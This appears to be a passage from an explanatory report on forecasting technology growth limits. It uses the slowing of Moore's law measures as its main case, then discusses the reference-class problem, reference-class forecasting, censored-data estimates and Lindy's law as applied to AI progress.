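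*Droplet-Based Microfluidic Thermal Management Methods for High Performance Electronic Devices* dates the plateau in maximum clock speed to 2004 and gives heat as the main obstacle. Clock speeds have kept rising since then, but slowly. Intel's fastest processor of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, and its fastest desktop processor of 2024 can reach 6.2 gigahertz for short periods. That is a gain of 2.5% a year, whereas clock speeds used to double every few years. The limit also depends on cooling, and enthusiasts who cool processors with liquid helium have run them above 9 gigahertz. The SR-71's top speed similarly depended on the temperature at its compressor.

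Transistor counts kept rising because a chip can use extra transistors without running them faster. Horowitz and colleagues point out that two circuits at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy, if the task can be split between them. So manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on one chip. They also leave parts of the chip switched off at any moment, and engineers call these parts dark silicon.

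Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that adding transistors without Dennard scaling would eventually melt the chip. This is true if all the transistors switch at full speed. But transistor counts have kept growing for about twenty years since Dennard scaling ended, so Dennard scaling was more necessary for faster clocks than for higher counts.

### Energy and cost

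Energy per operation and cost per transistor both fall as the technology improves, so their limit is a floor. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of AI chips, gives estimates for recent manufacturing generations relative to the one that the industry calls 12 nm. (These labels are marketing names and no longer correspond to any length on the chip.)

| Generation | Area per transistor | Power | Wafer price | Cost per transistor |
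|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.69 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 0.22 | 0.43 | 2.11 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 0.14 | 0.43 | 2.62 | 0.50 |

Under Dennard scaling, the number of operations per joule doubled about every 18 months, according to the encyclopedia article *Dennard scaling*. The table shows no reduction in power between 5 and 3 nm, but TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, advertised up to 30% less power at the same speed for its 3 nm generation. It advertised another 25 to 30% for its 2 nm generation, which went into production in late 2025. Manufacturers' figures tend to describe favourable cases, but these make it hard to say that the energy per switch has reached its lower limit.

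Energy per operation also depends on the design of the whole processor. When Horowitz and colleagues removed the effect of better transistors from twenty years of processor data, energy per operation still varied by more than a factor of ten. They add that a better algorithm or specialised hardware can sometimes reduce it by orders of magnitude. Energy per operation can therefore keep falling after transistors stop improving, down to limits set by thermodynamics.

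The cost of a transistor fell by more than 30% a year for fifty years, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*. Estimates of what happened next conflict. Asterisk, using data from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reports that the cost was lowest at the 28 nm generation of 2011 and has risen since. In *Defying Moore*, the cost halves between 12 and 3 nm, though only 4% of the fall comes in the last step. That article's figures are also slightly inconsistent. A transistor's cost should be roughly the wafer price times the transistor's area, which gives 0.37 of the 12 nm cost at 3 nm, but the published estimate is 0.50. That estimate may allow for more defective chips or come from a different source.

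Savings have shrunk because wafers have become more expensive. Smaller transistors need more expensive factories, and *The real cost of sequencing* gives the name Rock's law to the rule that a factory's cost doubles about every four years. Each transistor got cheaper as long as density grew faster than the price of a wafer. This limit is economic, and a cheaper way to print circuits could move it.

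Rhines (2019), by contrast, describes revenue per transistor as following a predictable learning curve since 1954, with no sign of a floor. This may be because he counts every transistor sold. Most of them are in memory chips, where stacked layers have kept costs falling, whereas Asterisk and *Defying Moore* cover processors. A forecaster who says that cost per transistor has stopped falling needs to specify whether the claim covers processors, memory chips or all transistors.

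### Six waves in Intel's chips

Burg and Ausubel tested whether transistor density had grown exponentially or in a series of S-curves. They took the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, the last year before Intel stopped publishing the figures they needed. They fitted three models to the logarithm of density: two exponential stretches with different growth rates, a sum of two logistic curves, and a sum of six. Ausubel also helped describe England's population as a sum of logistic curves.

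The two logistic curves in the sum have inflection points in 1979 and 2008, and each takes 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Their ceilings are about 3,000 and 10 million transistors per square millimetre. In the version with six curves, the ceilings are roughly 18, 350, 2,800, 31,000, 680,000 and 10 million. (The published table gives a ceiling about 900 times as high for the last curve, but this is probably a misprint, since it lies far outside its own confidence interval.) Burg and Ausubel describe a typical wave as a tenfold rise in about six years followed by at least three years with almost no growth.

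The score used to compare the models rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower values being better. The exponential model scored −26, the model with two logistic curves −40, and the model with six −46. The exponential model also fell below every measurement after 1999, which is a better reason to reject it than its score.

The evidence for exactly six waves is weaker. Six logistic curves have 18 parameters, and there are at most 55 measurements, one chip a year. Burg and Ausubel also found their starting values with a procedure that looked for steep rises followed by flat stretches, so it was likely to find waves. Some steps are bound to appear in such data because a manufacturer introduces a new process every few years and sells chips made with it in between.

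They link the waves to inventions such as silicon gates and ultraviolet lithography, but the dates match only loosely. The fifth wave, for example, reached a tenth of its ceiling around 1996, seven years after the processor they associate with it. The waves could still be real, but a forecaster couldn't have used these inventions to predict when each wave would begin.

The ceiling of 10 million transistors per square millimetre is the most useful result for testing the method, and chips had already passed it when the paper appeared. On the fitted curve, density reached about 90% of that ceiling in 2013. The Cerebras chip that Burg and Ausubel mention has about 26 million transistors per square millimetre, and the H100, which came out a year after their paper, has 98 million. These are not Intel processors, and some designs pack transistors more tightly than others, but that is unlikely to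 explain a tenfold difference. The fit placed the ceiling just above the last measurements, which is the usual bias of logistic fits.

Burg and Ausubel thought another wave would carry density past 10 million transistors per square millimetre, and suggested demand for AI hardware as a possible cause. In what they call a speculative leap, they fitted one more logistic curve to the midpoints of the six waves and concluded that density might level off after one or two further waves. That curve is based on six points, each itself estimated from a fit. If each further wave raises density tenfold, the H100 is already at the end of the first, and a second would end near a billion transistors per square millimetre.

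### A Gompertz curve for every transistor ever made

Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, forecast on the industry website SemiWiki that silicon will take much longer to reach its limit. He fitted a Gompertz curve to the total number of silicon transistors ever made. The curve has its inflection point in about 2038 and levels off in the 2050s or 2060s. Rhines also published a book on such forecasts, *Predicting Semiconductor Business Trends After Moore's Law* (2019).

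Rhines supports the method with the example of notebook computers. He fitted a Gompertz curve to sales up to 2001, and its forecast for 2016 was almost identical to the actual total. The result is impressive, but he chose the example himself, and notebook sales were probably further along their growth curve in 2001 than transistors were in 2019.

In 2018, the total number of transistors was growing by roughly half each year. A Gompertz curve with that growth rate and an inflection point in 2038 would put the 2018 total at 0.7% of its ceiling. At such an early stage, the forecast depends almost entirely on assuming a Gompertz curve. Rhines gives no reason to prefer it to a logistic curve and no margin of error.

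SemiWiki also misplaces the inflection point, putting it 37% of the way along the time axis. The curve inflects when it reaches 37% of its ceiling, and the time axis has no end from which to calculate a percentage. The Elec's *Semicon Korea 2019 Keynote speech* (2019) reports the same forecast with a "peak growth" of 36%, which is probably this share of the ceiling mistaken for a growth rate.

The total number of silicon transistors ever made can level off only if production nearly stops. On Rhines's curve, yearly production peaks in 2038 and then declines until almost nobody makes them. He expects alternatives to have replaced them by then. This is a forecast about what customers will buy, so it is compatible with transistor density reaching its limit in 2025 or never.

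The two studies put silicon at about 90% of one ceiling in 2013 and at less than 1% of another in 2018. They don't contradict each other, because the first ceiling applies to chip density and the second to the number of transistors that people will ever want.

### Predictions of the end

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law was dead. A few days later Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said that it was alive. Huang was talking about the price of chips, and Gelsinger about how many transistors Intel expected to fit in a package. Earlier predictions are also easier to judge if we separate them by measure:

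| Year | Forecaster | Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Hoeneisen and Mead | Density | At most 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre | Too low by a factor of 100 or more |
| 1975 | Moore | Transistors per chip | Doubling time rises from one year to two | Right |
| 1995 | Davari, Dennard and Shahidi | Voltage and leakage | Manageable until about 2004 | Right |
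| 2016 | Industry roadmap (ITRS) | Transistor size | No longer worth shrinking after 2021 | Too early |
| 2019 | Rhines | Total transistors made | Yearly production peaks around 2038 | Open |
| 2021 | Burg and Ausubel | Density | Current wave ends at 10 million per square millimetre | Too low |

Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead based their limit on physics, chiefly the voltage at which the insulating layer under the gate breaks down. But they calculated the limit only for the transistor design of 1972, and later transistors used lower voltages, different insulators and different shapes.

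The successful forecasts were narrower. In 1975, Moore predicted only that one source of growth would run out. In 1995, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi were concerned with leakage, which Dennard had already noted as a problem in 1974. Neither forecast implied that transistor counts would stop growing. People who took the end of rising clock speeds to mean that Moore's law as a whole was over were wrong about counts and density for at least another twenty years.

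Burg and Ausubel also cite researchers who expected Moore's law for silicon to fail around 2020. Whether they were right depends on the measure. Transistor counts and density have continued to grow, but the cost of a transistor in a processor has fallen very little since then, if at all. Asterisk reports a forecast by Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's later roadmap, that lithography will reach its limits around 2029. It also cites a minimum gate length of 4 to 5 nm and expects the industry to reach it by 2030. Chips labelled 3 nm have not passed this limit, because their gates are several times longer than the label suggests.

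### Which measures have finished

As of 2026, clock speed is the only one of the five measures that clearly counts as a finished case:

| Measure | During rapid growth | Now | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | Doubled about every two years | 336 billion, doubling every 23 months | Growing |
| Transistors per square millimetre | Doubled every 17, later 33 months | About 200 million, doubling every 45 months | Slowing |
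| Clock speed | Doubled with each generation | Up to 6.2 gigahertz, rising 2.5% a year | Finished |
| Energy per operation | Halved every 18 months | Falls by up to 30% per generation | Slowing |
| Cost per transistor in processors | Fell by 30% a year | Estimates range from a small fall to a rise | Possibly finished |

Clock speed is an awkward reference case because its growth hardly slowed before it stopped. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the data up to 2003 would have seen a doubling in every generation and no sign of a ceiling, much as in Sandberg and colleagues' example of damping that sets in late. The warning came from engineers who understood leakage and was in print nine years before clock speeds levelled off.

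Cost per transistor would be a useful second case because its limit is economic, and many technologies face economic limits. But a forecaster would have to choose between data showing that the decline ended in 2011 and data showing that the cost was still falling slightly at 3 nm. The decline could also resume if wafer prices fell.

Transistor density is still growing, but more slowly than before. TSMC advertises its 2 nm generation as only about 15% denser than the previous one for a typical mix of circuits, so growth may slow further over the next few years. On a logistic curve, a doubling time that has lengthened from 17 to 45 months would put density at 62% of its ceiling. That estimate deserves little confidence, because Burg and Ausubel's curve put density at about 90% of its ceiling in 2013, yet the densest large chips now have about twenty times as many transistors per square millimetre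 as Intel's did then.

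## The reference-class problem

Clock speed is a finished case, but it isn't necessarily the right comparison for another trend. A forecaster has to decide whether the new trend belongs with clock speeds, with transistor counts or with something outside computing. Every case belongs to many classes, and the forecast depends on which one the forecaster chooses. Philosophers of probability have discussed this difficulty since the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach named it the reference-class problem in the twentieth.

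### One case in two classes

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, writes freq(T|R) for the share of a class R that has the feature T. The usual inference from a class to one of its members then runs as follows:

1. The individual c belongs to R.
2. freq(T|R) = r.
3. So the probability that c has T is r.

If c also belongs to another class with a different frequency, the same argument gives a different probability. All the premises can be true, so rechecking the data won't settle which probability to use.

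The logician John Venn gave an extreme example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira suffer from the change, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so the two statistics support opposite answers about whether he should go.

Both statistics can be correct. Suppose there are 1,000 English visitors and 1,000 visitors with tuberculosis, with 100 people in both groups. The move harms 900 of the English visitors and helps the other 100, while it helps 900 of the tuberculosis patients and harms the other 100. The 100 people in both groups could be the 100 English visitors who benefited or the 100 patients who were harmed, so the chance of harm for someone like Smith could be anything from 0 to 100%.

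Growth curves raise the same difficulty. Take the total computing power of the AI chips sold each year. It is a computing technology, like the number of transistors on a processor. It is also an investment boom, like the railway building of the 1840s, because it depends on how much companies are willing to spend. And it is an industrial product that comes out of factories, like cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster counts how many finished cases in each class grew at least another tenfold after their growth had slowed by a fifth:

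| Class | Share that grew at least another tenfold |
|---|---|
| Computing technologies | 60% |
| Industrial products | 40% |
| Investment booms | 10% |

All three descriptions of the trend are true, yet the forecast is 60%, 40% or 10% depending on which one the forecaster looks up.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Venn thought the choice of class was fairly easy when one class lies inside another. Smith is an animal, a mammal, a man and an Englishman, and nobody would estimate his chance of surviving the year from the death rate of animals in general. Members of the narrower classes resemble him more closely. But a very narrow class has too few members to give a stable average, so Venn advised narrowing the class only until the loss in numbers outweighs the gain in resemblance.

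Reichenbach, who defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long sequence of trials, turned this advice into a rule. *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* (Fetzer, 1977) quotes his recommendation to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". If a man is 21 and has tuberculosis, the right class is 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. A forecaster can ignore any feature that leaves the frequency unchanged, such as the man's initials.

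An invented example can illustrate the trade-off between using similar cases and using many cases. Suppose a trend has a 60% chance of growing another tenfold, the same as computing technologies in general. Such growth is less frequent in wider classes, so using one introduces a fixed error equal to the gap between its frequency and 60%. Small classes are more prone to chance error because they provide fewer cases. If a share p of a class grows another tenfold and the forecaster has n cases from it, the typical chance error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

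| Class | Cases | True share | Error from the wrong class | Chance error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 100 | 30% | 30 points | 5 points | 30 points |
| Electronic technologies | 25 | 40% | 20 points | 10 points | 22 points |
| Computing technologies | 5 | 60% | 0 | 22 points | 22 points |
| The single most similar technology | 1 | 60% | 0 | 49 points | 49 points |

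Narrowing the class from 100 cases to 25 reduces the error by about a quarter. Narrowing it again to five doesn't reduce the error further, because the increase in chance error offsets the benefit of a closer match. With one case, the forecast can only be 0 or 100%. In practice, a forecaster can calculate the chance error but not the error from using the wrong class, which depends on the unknown chance for the trend in question, so "reliable" has no fixed meaning in Reichenbach's rule.

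Fetzer objects that the rule fails when we follow it all the way. He describes a morning when his car would not start. The car was a red 1970 Audi with 88,358.4 miles on the odometer, the weather was misty, and he had drunk a cup of coffee half an hour before. With enough such details, any event becomes the only member of its class. We then cannot use frequencies to find out which details mattered, because there is nothing to compare the event with.

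Reichenbach can reasonably reply that he never recommended a class of one. A forecaster stops narrowing the class when there are too few data for reliable statistics. Reichenbach accepted that the choice of class depends on what people know at the time, though the frequency within each class does not. Fetzer finds this unsatisfactory as an account of probability, which he prefers to treat as a tendency of the physical set-up. On his view, moisture in the car's distributor may have been relevant but his flannel overshirt was not, whatever the statistics show.

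The rule is less useful when two classes overlap and nobody has data on people or things that belong to both. Reichenbach thought the only remedy was to collect more data. Thorn disagrees, and proposes a formula that needs only the two known frequencies, r₁ and r₂:

p = r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

In Thorn's example, Robert lives on the south side of the third floor of an apartment building. The rate of car ownership is 60% among south-side residents and 40% among third-floor residents. Thorn considers every pair of one south-side resident and one third-floor resident, and keeps the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is such a pair, since he must match himself. Both members own a car in 0.24/(0.24 + 0.24) of these pairs, so the probability that Robert owns a car is 50%.

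Thorn defends this answer by arguing that the evidence from one class favours ownership exactly as strongly as the evidence from the other counts against it. That is persuasive if we know nothing about the rest of the building. But if only 20% of all residents own a car, both of Robert's classes have above-average ownership. If the two features are also independent among owners and among non-owners, the probability that he owns a car is 80%. The formula still gives 50% because it has no term for the ownership rate in the whole building.

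It also gives too strong an answer when two classes share most of their members. Two frequencies of 80% combine to 94%, which is sensible if they come from separate bodies of evidence. But "semiconductor products" and "computing technologies" share many of the same finished cases, so a forecaster who combines them counts those cases twice.

Venn considered a more practical solution, in which an insurance office charges Smith either the rate for English travellers or the rate for tuberculosis patients. Over many customers, either table would cover the office's costs, but only while the mix of customers stays the same. Once English patients discover that they pay less as patients, they will all apply as patients, and the tables will no longer be right. A forecast of a technology's limit can similarly change the trend it describes if investors believe it and stop paying for growth. A forecaster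 who wants the ceiling of one trend also has no long run of cases over which errors could average out.

### Other interpretations of probability

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects both Reichenbach's definition of probability as a frequency and the main alternatives, at least in the versions of those alternatives that tell people what to expect.

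On the classical interpretation, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, so we have to decide how to divide up the possibilities. Suppose we know only that a ceiling lies between 1 and 100 times the current level. If every level in that range is equally likely, the chance of a ceiling below 10 is 9%. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance is 50%. The logical interpretation treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. That degree similarly depends on which facts we count as evidence and on the language we use to describe them.

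Fetzer prefers an account in which probability is a physical tendency. If the tendency belongs to a type of set-up, we still have to choose which features define the type. Defenders of the account can answer that the tendency belongs to one particular set-up, with every cause included. That removes the choice, but the set-up occurs only once, so nobody can measure its tendency by repeating the trial.

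People who treat probability as a degree of belief can avoid the problem most easily. If the only requirement is that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, a forecaster may believe that a trend has a 35% chance of another tenfold rise. Hájek replies that such a theory avoids the problem by giving no reason to act on the number. If we also require beliefs to match known frequencies, we again have to ask which frequencies.

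A Bayesian forecaster still has to choose a reference class, but makes the choice in the prior, where readers may find it harder to see. In principle, the forecaster should use all the evidence at once, without selecting a class. But all the evidence about a trend describes that trend alone, and a class of one has no frequency. The forecaster therefore needs a prior, and has to decide how much the record of computing technologies counts in it compared with that of investment booms. Wagenvoort, for instance, built priors from 120 finished cases, but first had to decide that those cases were relevant to solar power.

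Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. A tenfold rise has one probability given that something is a computing technology, and another given that it is an investment boom. These probabilities don't contradict each other, and no further fact determines which is the trend's "real" probability. This removes the puzzle about what probabilities are, but Hájek concedes that it leaves open the practical question of which one to use when making a decision.

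### Inside and outside views

Forecasters often make a different mistake and consult no reference class at all. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the late 1970s that people planning a project look mainly at its details and neglect how long similar projects took. Kahneman later called this the inside view. A planner who takes the outside view ignores most of the details and starts from the results of similar projects.

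Kahneman's favourite example came from a team he was on that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members' estimates of how long the book would take all fell between 18 and 30 months, but it took eight years. After they had given their estimates, Kahneman asked a member with experience of such projects how other teams had done. The man recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had all taken at least seven years, although his own estimate had been as short as everyone else's.

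Fitting a curve to a trend's own measurements takes the inside view, while comparing the trend with finished cases takes the outside view. A forecaster who takes the outside view still has to choose a reference class. Kahneman's team could have compared its project with all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. Forecasters call it "reference class tennis" when each side in an argument keeps proposing the class that suits it.

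The outside view is not always better either. In 1976 the best evidence about the SR-71's top speed was the temperature limit of its engines, and a pilot would have learned much less from a table of earlier aircraft. Starting from a reference class is most justified when detailed estimates have a known bias, as they do in construction.

### Why the method works for construction projects

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. A planner picks a class of finished projects, works out the distribution of their results and uses it to adjust the estimate for the new project. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes this as a way to bypass human biases by going directly to outcomes. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005.

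Reference class forecasting was first used in October 2004, to review the business case for a tram line in Edinburgh. The official estimate was £320 million, a base cost of £256 million plus 25% for contingencies. The reviewers, Ove Arup and Partners Scotland, used British government guidance based on past rail projects. According to that guidance, a project needed a budget 40% above its base estimate to have an even chance of staying within it, and 57% above to have an 80% chance. For the tram, those budgets were £357 million and £400 million respectively.

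The tram opened in May 2014, three years late. It had cost £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices, even though it left out the planned stretch beyond the airport. The new forecast was closer than the original one, but the final cost was still 57% above its 80% estimate. One in five projects should exceed an 80% estimate, so a single overrun proves little. The reviewers had also warned that their figures were probably too low, because the guidance applied to projects at the final decision to build and the tram was at an earlier stage.

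The choice of reference class mattered even here. The same guidance gave an uplift of 32% for road projects at the 80% level, which would have put the cost at about £338 million. But nobody seriously proposed classing the tram as a road project. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies. Still, construction forecasters have several advantages that forecasters of technology ceilings mostly lack.

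Many similar rail projects have finished. The British guidance drew on 46, and cities keep building more. Wagenvoort's collection of 120 finished technologies is larger, but it pools very different things. Of the five measures of progress in chips, only clock speed has clearly finished growing.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for one individual. For example, a bank with a million borrowers can check whether people who are both young and self-employed repay as often as its model predicts, and correct the model if they don't. Someone forecasting a single technology's ceiling can't check their method this way, because they get only one result, perhaps decades later.

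Construction planners can also classify a project as rail before anyone knows its final cost, and different planners would usually choose the same category. Technologies have no such shared scheme. Jet aircraft could be classified as transport, military equipment or heat engines, and anyone classifying them today already knows that their speed record has not been broken since 1976.

Planners can divide the recorded final cost of a finished tram line by its original estimate and compare that ratio across construction projects. Few growth ceilings are as definite as a final cost. The populations of the United States and Japan, for example, both grew past levels that had looked like limits. A forecaster who compares ceilings also has to choose a starting point for each trend, whereas a construction project starts with the decision to build.

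The method also works because many overruns have the same cause. Cantarelli and colleagues refer to chronic optimism in project planning, which is likely to affect the next railway much as it affected the last one. Technologies, however, stop growing for many different reasons, so a distribution of past ceilings mixes ceilings set by heat limits, lack of money and markets where everyone already owns the product.

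### Choosing by shared cause

Venn's practical answer to the question about Madeira was that Smith should go by the figures for tuberculosis patients, because the state of his lungs probably has more to do with his health than his place of birth does. Venn added that this conclusion draws on medical knowledge and doesn't follow from the two statistics.

The same advice applies to growth curves. Clock speed and transistor counts are measures of the same chips, but clock speed has more in common with the SR-71's speed, because heat limited both. A forecaster who expects heat to limit a new trend has good reason to study those two cases together.

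Choosing past cases by what limited them requires the forecaster to know the limiting cause in advance. Engineers can sometimes identify it, as they did with leakage in transistors. But then they can often calculate the limit too, and the finished cases are mainly useful for showing how long people took to find a way round it. If the cause is unknown, choosing by cause means guessing what the forecaster wanted to learn. A forecaster can also describe a cause so broadly that it fits almost anything. For example, "it became too expensive" applies to supersonic aircraft, oil wells and abandoned railways.

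A forecaster could instead try to find the relevant features statistically. The philosopher James Franklin has proposed that a feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it, and that the ideal class contains everything that shares all the relevant features. For house prices, the number of bathrooms is relevant, but the owner's eye colour is not. This method is sound with data on thousands of sales but unreliable with only five finished technologies. Suppose two of the five had high ceilings and three had low ones. A yes-or-no feature with no connection to the outcome has a 1 in 16 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If a forecaster checks 20 such features, there is a 72% chance that at least one will do so.

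### Fixing the rule, weighting the classes and reporting the range

A forecaster can write down the rule for selecting cases before looking at their ceilings, to guard against trying one class after another until the answer looks right. For example, the rule might include every technology measured in physical units that has reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling and whose growth stopped because of heat. If the true share of tenfold rises is 30%, a class of five cases has a 16% chance of showing 60% or more by luck. Someone who tries ten separate classes of that size has an 83% chance of finding at least one that does.

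A fixed selection rule can still be a bad one. Someone has to choose the threshold and the definition of a technology, and a rule that admits only finished cases is itself biased. It is also hard to write a rule without being influenced by the outcomes, because people in the field already know how the famous cases ended. It helps if one person writes the rule, another applies it, and a third tests it on old data. Wagenvoort repeated his tests with the 34 series he had removed, which let readers see how much his judgement had affected the results.

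If several classes seem relevant, the forecaster can take a weighted average of their frequencies and state the weights. For the three classes with frequencies of 60%, 40% and 10%, equal weights give 37%. The average is 46% if computing technologies get three-fifths of the weight and the other two classes a fifth each, and 26% if investment booms get the three-fifths instead. Readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own and recalculate.

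The result depends on how we combine the numbers as well as how we weight them. An equal average gives 37%, while using Thorn's formula on two of the classes and then adding the third gives 10%. An average is suitable if we think one of the classes is right but don't know which. Thorn's formula treats each class as separate evidence about the same trend, so the 60% and the 40% cancel out and only the investment booms affect the result.

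When a forecaster is unsure which reference class applies, it is better to divide the probability among the ceilings the classes imply than to average them. Suppose one class implies a ceiling of about 3 times the current level and another implies about 300 times. Averaging the logarithms gives 30, but hardly any case in either class may have stopped near that level. An equal division would put half the probability on values around 3 and half on values around 300. The weights could in principle come from hindcasts, with more weight on classes that gave accurate forecasts of past ceilings, but this requires many past forecasts and again assumes that the new trend resembles the old ones.

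The most modest approach is to report the result for each class separately. A range such as "10% to 80%" or "10% to 60%" shows readers how much the forecast depends on the choice of class, and they may not need a single number. If a company should build a factory whenever the chance of a tenfold rise is above 5%, all three classes in the example favour building it. If the threshold is 30%, the decision depends on whether the investment booms are the right comparison, so the company knows what to investigate.

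Someone still has to decide which classes to list. Adding a far-fetched class widens the range, and leaving out an awkward one makes the forecast look more certain than it is. The right answer may also lie outside the range. In Venn's example, the chance of harm is 10% in one class and 90% in the other, but among English patients who go to Madeira it could be 0% or 100%.

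## Using only finished trends, and forecasting without them

Forecasters usually drop trends that are still growing from their reference class, as Wilson and colleagues did with solar power, because those trends have no ceiling yet to compare with. This biases the sample, because among trends that began at about the same time, the finished ones are those that stopped early.

### Counting the trends that are still growing

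Statisticians call an observation censored if they know only that the value lies above some limit. A doctor who follows patients for five years learns how long some of them lived, but knows only that the survivors lived at least five years. A trend that is still growing after 50 years is also censored, because we know only that it will last more than 50 years and that its ceiling is at least its current level.

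Suppose a forecaster follows ten trends that all began 50 years ago. Four stopped, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and six are still growing. The four finished trends have a median life of 25 years. But the other six will each last more than 50 years, so the median for all ten is more than twice the median for the finished trends.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses both finished and censored cases. At each age tᵢ when a trend stopped, the forecaster counts the trends that were still growing just before, nᵢ, and those that stopped, dᵢ. The share of trends that survive past age t is then

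S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every stopping age up to t

For the ten trends, this gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7, or 60%. A simple count gives the same answer because the forecaster followed every trend for 50 years. The method becomes useful when trends began at different times. Suppose that, of the six trends still growing, two are 15 years old, one is 25 and three are 50:

| Age at which a trend stopped | Still growing just before | Stopped | Share surviving past this age |
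|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 77% |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 62% |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 46% |

The two youngest trends count only in the first row, because nobody knows yet whether they will last 20 years. The median life is now 40 years, still well above the 25 years from finished trends alone.

With only ten trends, the estimate is rough. A 95% range for the 60% in the original example runs from about 31% to 83%, and the data don't cover what happens after 50 years. The method also assumes that trends drop out of the data for reasons unrelated to how soon they will stop, which can be false. Intel stopped publishing the figures behind its transistor densities after 2013. If companies tend to publish less when progress slows, the series that break off are the ones closest to their end, and the estimate would be too high.

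The same calculation works for ceilings, with levels in place of ages. In an earlier example, five finished cases ended at 3, 5, 8, 20 and 60 times the level at which their growth first slowed by a fifth. Two of the five, or 40%, grew more than tenfold after that point. Suppose two more trends have grown 10-fold and 40-fold since that point and are still growing. Including them raises the share that grow more than tenfold to 57%, and the median from 8 to 20.

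This version needs more care because slow-growing trends drop out at low levels. If slow trends also tend to have unusually high or low ceilings, then whether a trend drops out is related to its ceiling. Wilson and colleagues found that technologies that took longer to grow tended to have higher ceilings.

### Trends that people remember

Well-known trends have the opposite bias. People remember the line Moore drew through five data points because the trend continued. Other engineers in the 1960s presumably drew similar lines that failed within a few years and were forgotten. A forecaster who lists trends from memory will therefore include too many long ones.

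A milder form of this bias affects even a complete list of the trends in progress on a given day. Suppose two trends begin every year, one lasting 5 years and the other 50. At any moment, 5 short trends and 50 long ones are in progress, so 91% of those on the list are long, although only half of new trends are. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives the general rule. If w(T) is the probability density of lifetimes among all phenomena, the density among those in progress is proportional to T w(T).

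The standard correction is to count each trend only from the age at which it entered the sample. Moore's law had six years of data in 1965, so someone who picked it then could use it as evidence about how long six-year-old trends last. If someone picks it today because it is famous, its first sixty years don't count, since it would not be famous if it had stopped. It is then evidence only about what happens to trends of its present age.

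A collection of finished cases and a list of famous ones are therefore biased in opposite directions. Mixing them does not give a fair sample, because nobody knows the size of either bias.

### A trend's age as a forecast

A forecaster who trusts none of the comparison cases still knows how long the current trend has lasted. According to Lindy's law, the trend will probably last about as long again. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law after an anecdote about the future careers of comedians at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) works out which distributions of lifetimes produce this pattern.

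The simplest is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond time t falls as a power of t. For a trend that has already reached age a,

P(T > t) = (a/t)^α

where T is the trend's total life and α is the exponent. To find the median, set the probability to one half, which gives t = 2^(1/α) a. If α is 1, the median total life is 2a, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The chance that the trend ends within the next x years is

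1 − (a/(a + x))^α

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied this to AI in May 2026. He dated the current trend from 2019, making it seven years old, and put the chance that it would end within two years at 1 − 7/9, or 22%. He offered this as a default for people who treat AI as a complete mystery, and recommended understanding the process where possible.

Alexander's rule concerns the time until a trend "changes shape", and an acceleration changes the shape too. The 22% therefore includes any chance that AI progress speeds up, and if that might happen, the chance of a plateau must be lower than 22%.

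He also wrote that he didn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. Ord offers one possible meaning. If a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, each year it survives is evidence that the chance is small. Its expected remaining life therefore gets longer, even though its actual chance of ending each year hasn't changed. If every yearly chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, then after n years the chance of ending in the next year is 1/(n + 2), as Pierre-Simon Laplace showed in the early nineteenth century. For a seven-year-old trend, that chance is 1/9 in the next year and, if the trend survives, 1/10 in the year after. The chance of surviving both years is 8/9 × 9/10, or 80%, so the chance of ending within two years is 20%, close to Alexander's figure.

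Other assumptions change the exponent. If the risk of ending grows in proportion to the trend's age, and only the scale of that risk is unknown, Ord's formula gives an exponent of 2. The chance of ending within two years is then 40%, and the median remaining life is 2.9 years. If the trend depends on an underlying strength that drifts at random, and ends when that strength falls below a threshold, the exponent is 1/2. That gives a 12% chance of ending within two years and a median remaining life of 21 years.

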